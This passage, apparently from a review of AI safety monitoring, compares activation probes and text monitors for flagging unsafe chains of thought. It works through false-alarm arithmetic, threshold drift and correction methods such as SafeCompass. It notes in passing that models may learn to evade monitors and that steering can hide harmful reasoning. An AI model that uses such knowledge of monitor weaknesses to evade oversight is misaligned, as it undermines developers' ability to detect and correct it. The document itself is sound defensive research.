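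TACIT also has no access to the activations of the agent it monitors. Some of the test transcripts came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, for which it had only a record of their actions. In principle, a text monitor could therefore detect everything TACIT does. Reading the monitoring model's activations mainly produces a judgment faster and with less compute. TACIT took 40 milliseconds per transcript, compared with 53 for AgentDoG and 215 for Qwen3Guard, which writes out a longer verdict. Single-layer probes worked best at layer 22 of 36, so the monitor could save more time by skipping the remaining layers.

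### Access, upkeep and false alarms

Monitoring a model's activations requires access to them while the model runs. The developer and anyone running an open model have this access, but a company that uses a model through an online service usually sees only text. A text monitor can also be used on a new model without changing the monitor's instructions. A lens or probe has to be refitted, because the same direction can mean something different in another model, and further training can change the directions within one model. Each probe also needs labelled examples of the behaviour it detects, which are hard to collect for rare kinds of misconduct.

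False alarms are a problem for any monitor when unsafe behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 chains of thought are unsafe, and a probe catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the safe ones. It flags 90 unsafe chains and 4,995 safe ones, so only about 1.8% of the flagged chains a reviewer reads would be unsafe. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe chains are.

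One remedy is to have a text monitor check only the chains that the probe flags. If it confirms 90% of the unsafe chains and 5% of the false alarms, 81 unsafe and about 250 safe chains remain, so nearly a quarter of the alarms are correct. The probe checks every chain, while the text monitor, which needs more compute, checks only about 5% of them. But this calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both react to alarming words in "How to kill a Python process", the text monitor will remove fewer false alarms. The text monitor also can't catch unsafe chains that the probe misses.

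A monitor's threshold needs regular checking. Ivanova and colleagues found several cases where a method still ranked new examples reasonably well but its old threshold no longer separated them. Training or attacks that target a monitor may also lead a model to evade it.

### Responding to an alarm

How many false alarms a developer can tolerate depends on their consequences. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if generating another response takes little compute. Discarding and regenerating 5% of safe responses adds roughly 5% to the compute needed to generate them. Refusing 5% of safe requests would be much worse for users. Regenerating helps less if the prompt itself triggers the alarm, because the next attempt will probably trigger it again.

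*SafeCompass* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the reasoning instead of discarding it. It monitors the model's internal states as the model writes and steers the reasoning only when those states indicate that it is becoming dangerous. Earlier defences inserted safety phrases into the chain of thought, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these methods fail to balance protection against needless refusals. They report that *SafeCompass* made successful attacks ten times rarer in the best case. The benefit depends on whether the internal states correctly show when to intervene.

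Monitors that read only the text can correct reasoning in a similar way. *SFCoT* (2026) scores every written step and stops the model if a step is clearly unsafe. For a doubtful step, it generates several paraphrases and rewrites the step if their safety scores differ widely. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) rejects an unsafe step and inserts "Wait, think safely". Doing this in the first few steps was enough to restore safe behaviour. To test whether the layer reading itself improves safety, a study could use the same correction in two groups, triggering it from activations in one and from text in the other.

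If a system steers a model away from a harmful plan and stores only the finished chain of thought, a later reader will see reasoning that looks safe. Developers would need to keep the original reasoning step and the monitor reading that triggered the alarm, so they could tell whether the model had started to plan something harmful or the monitor had made a mistake. For an agent, the alarm also has to come before an irreversible action, such as sending a payment.
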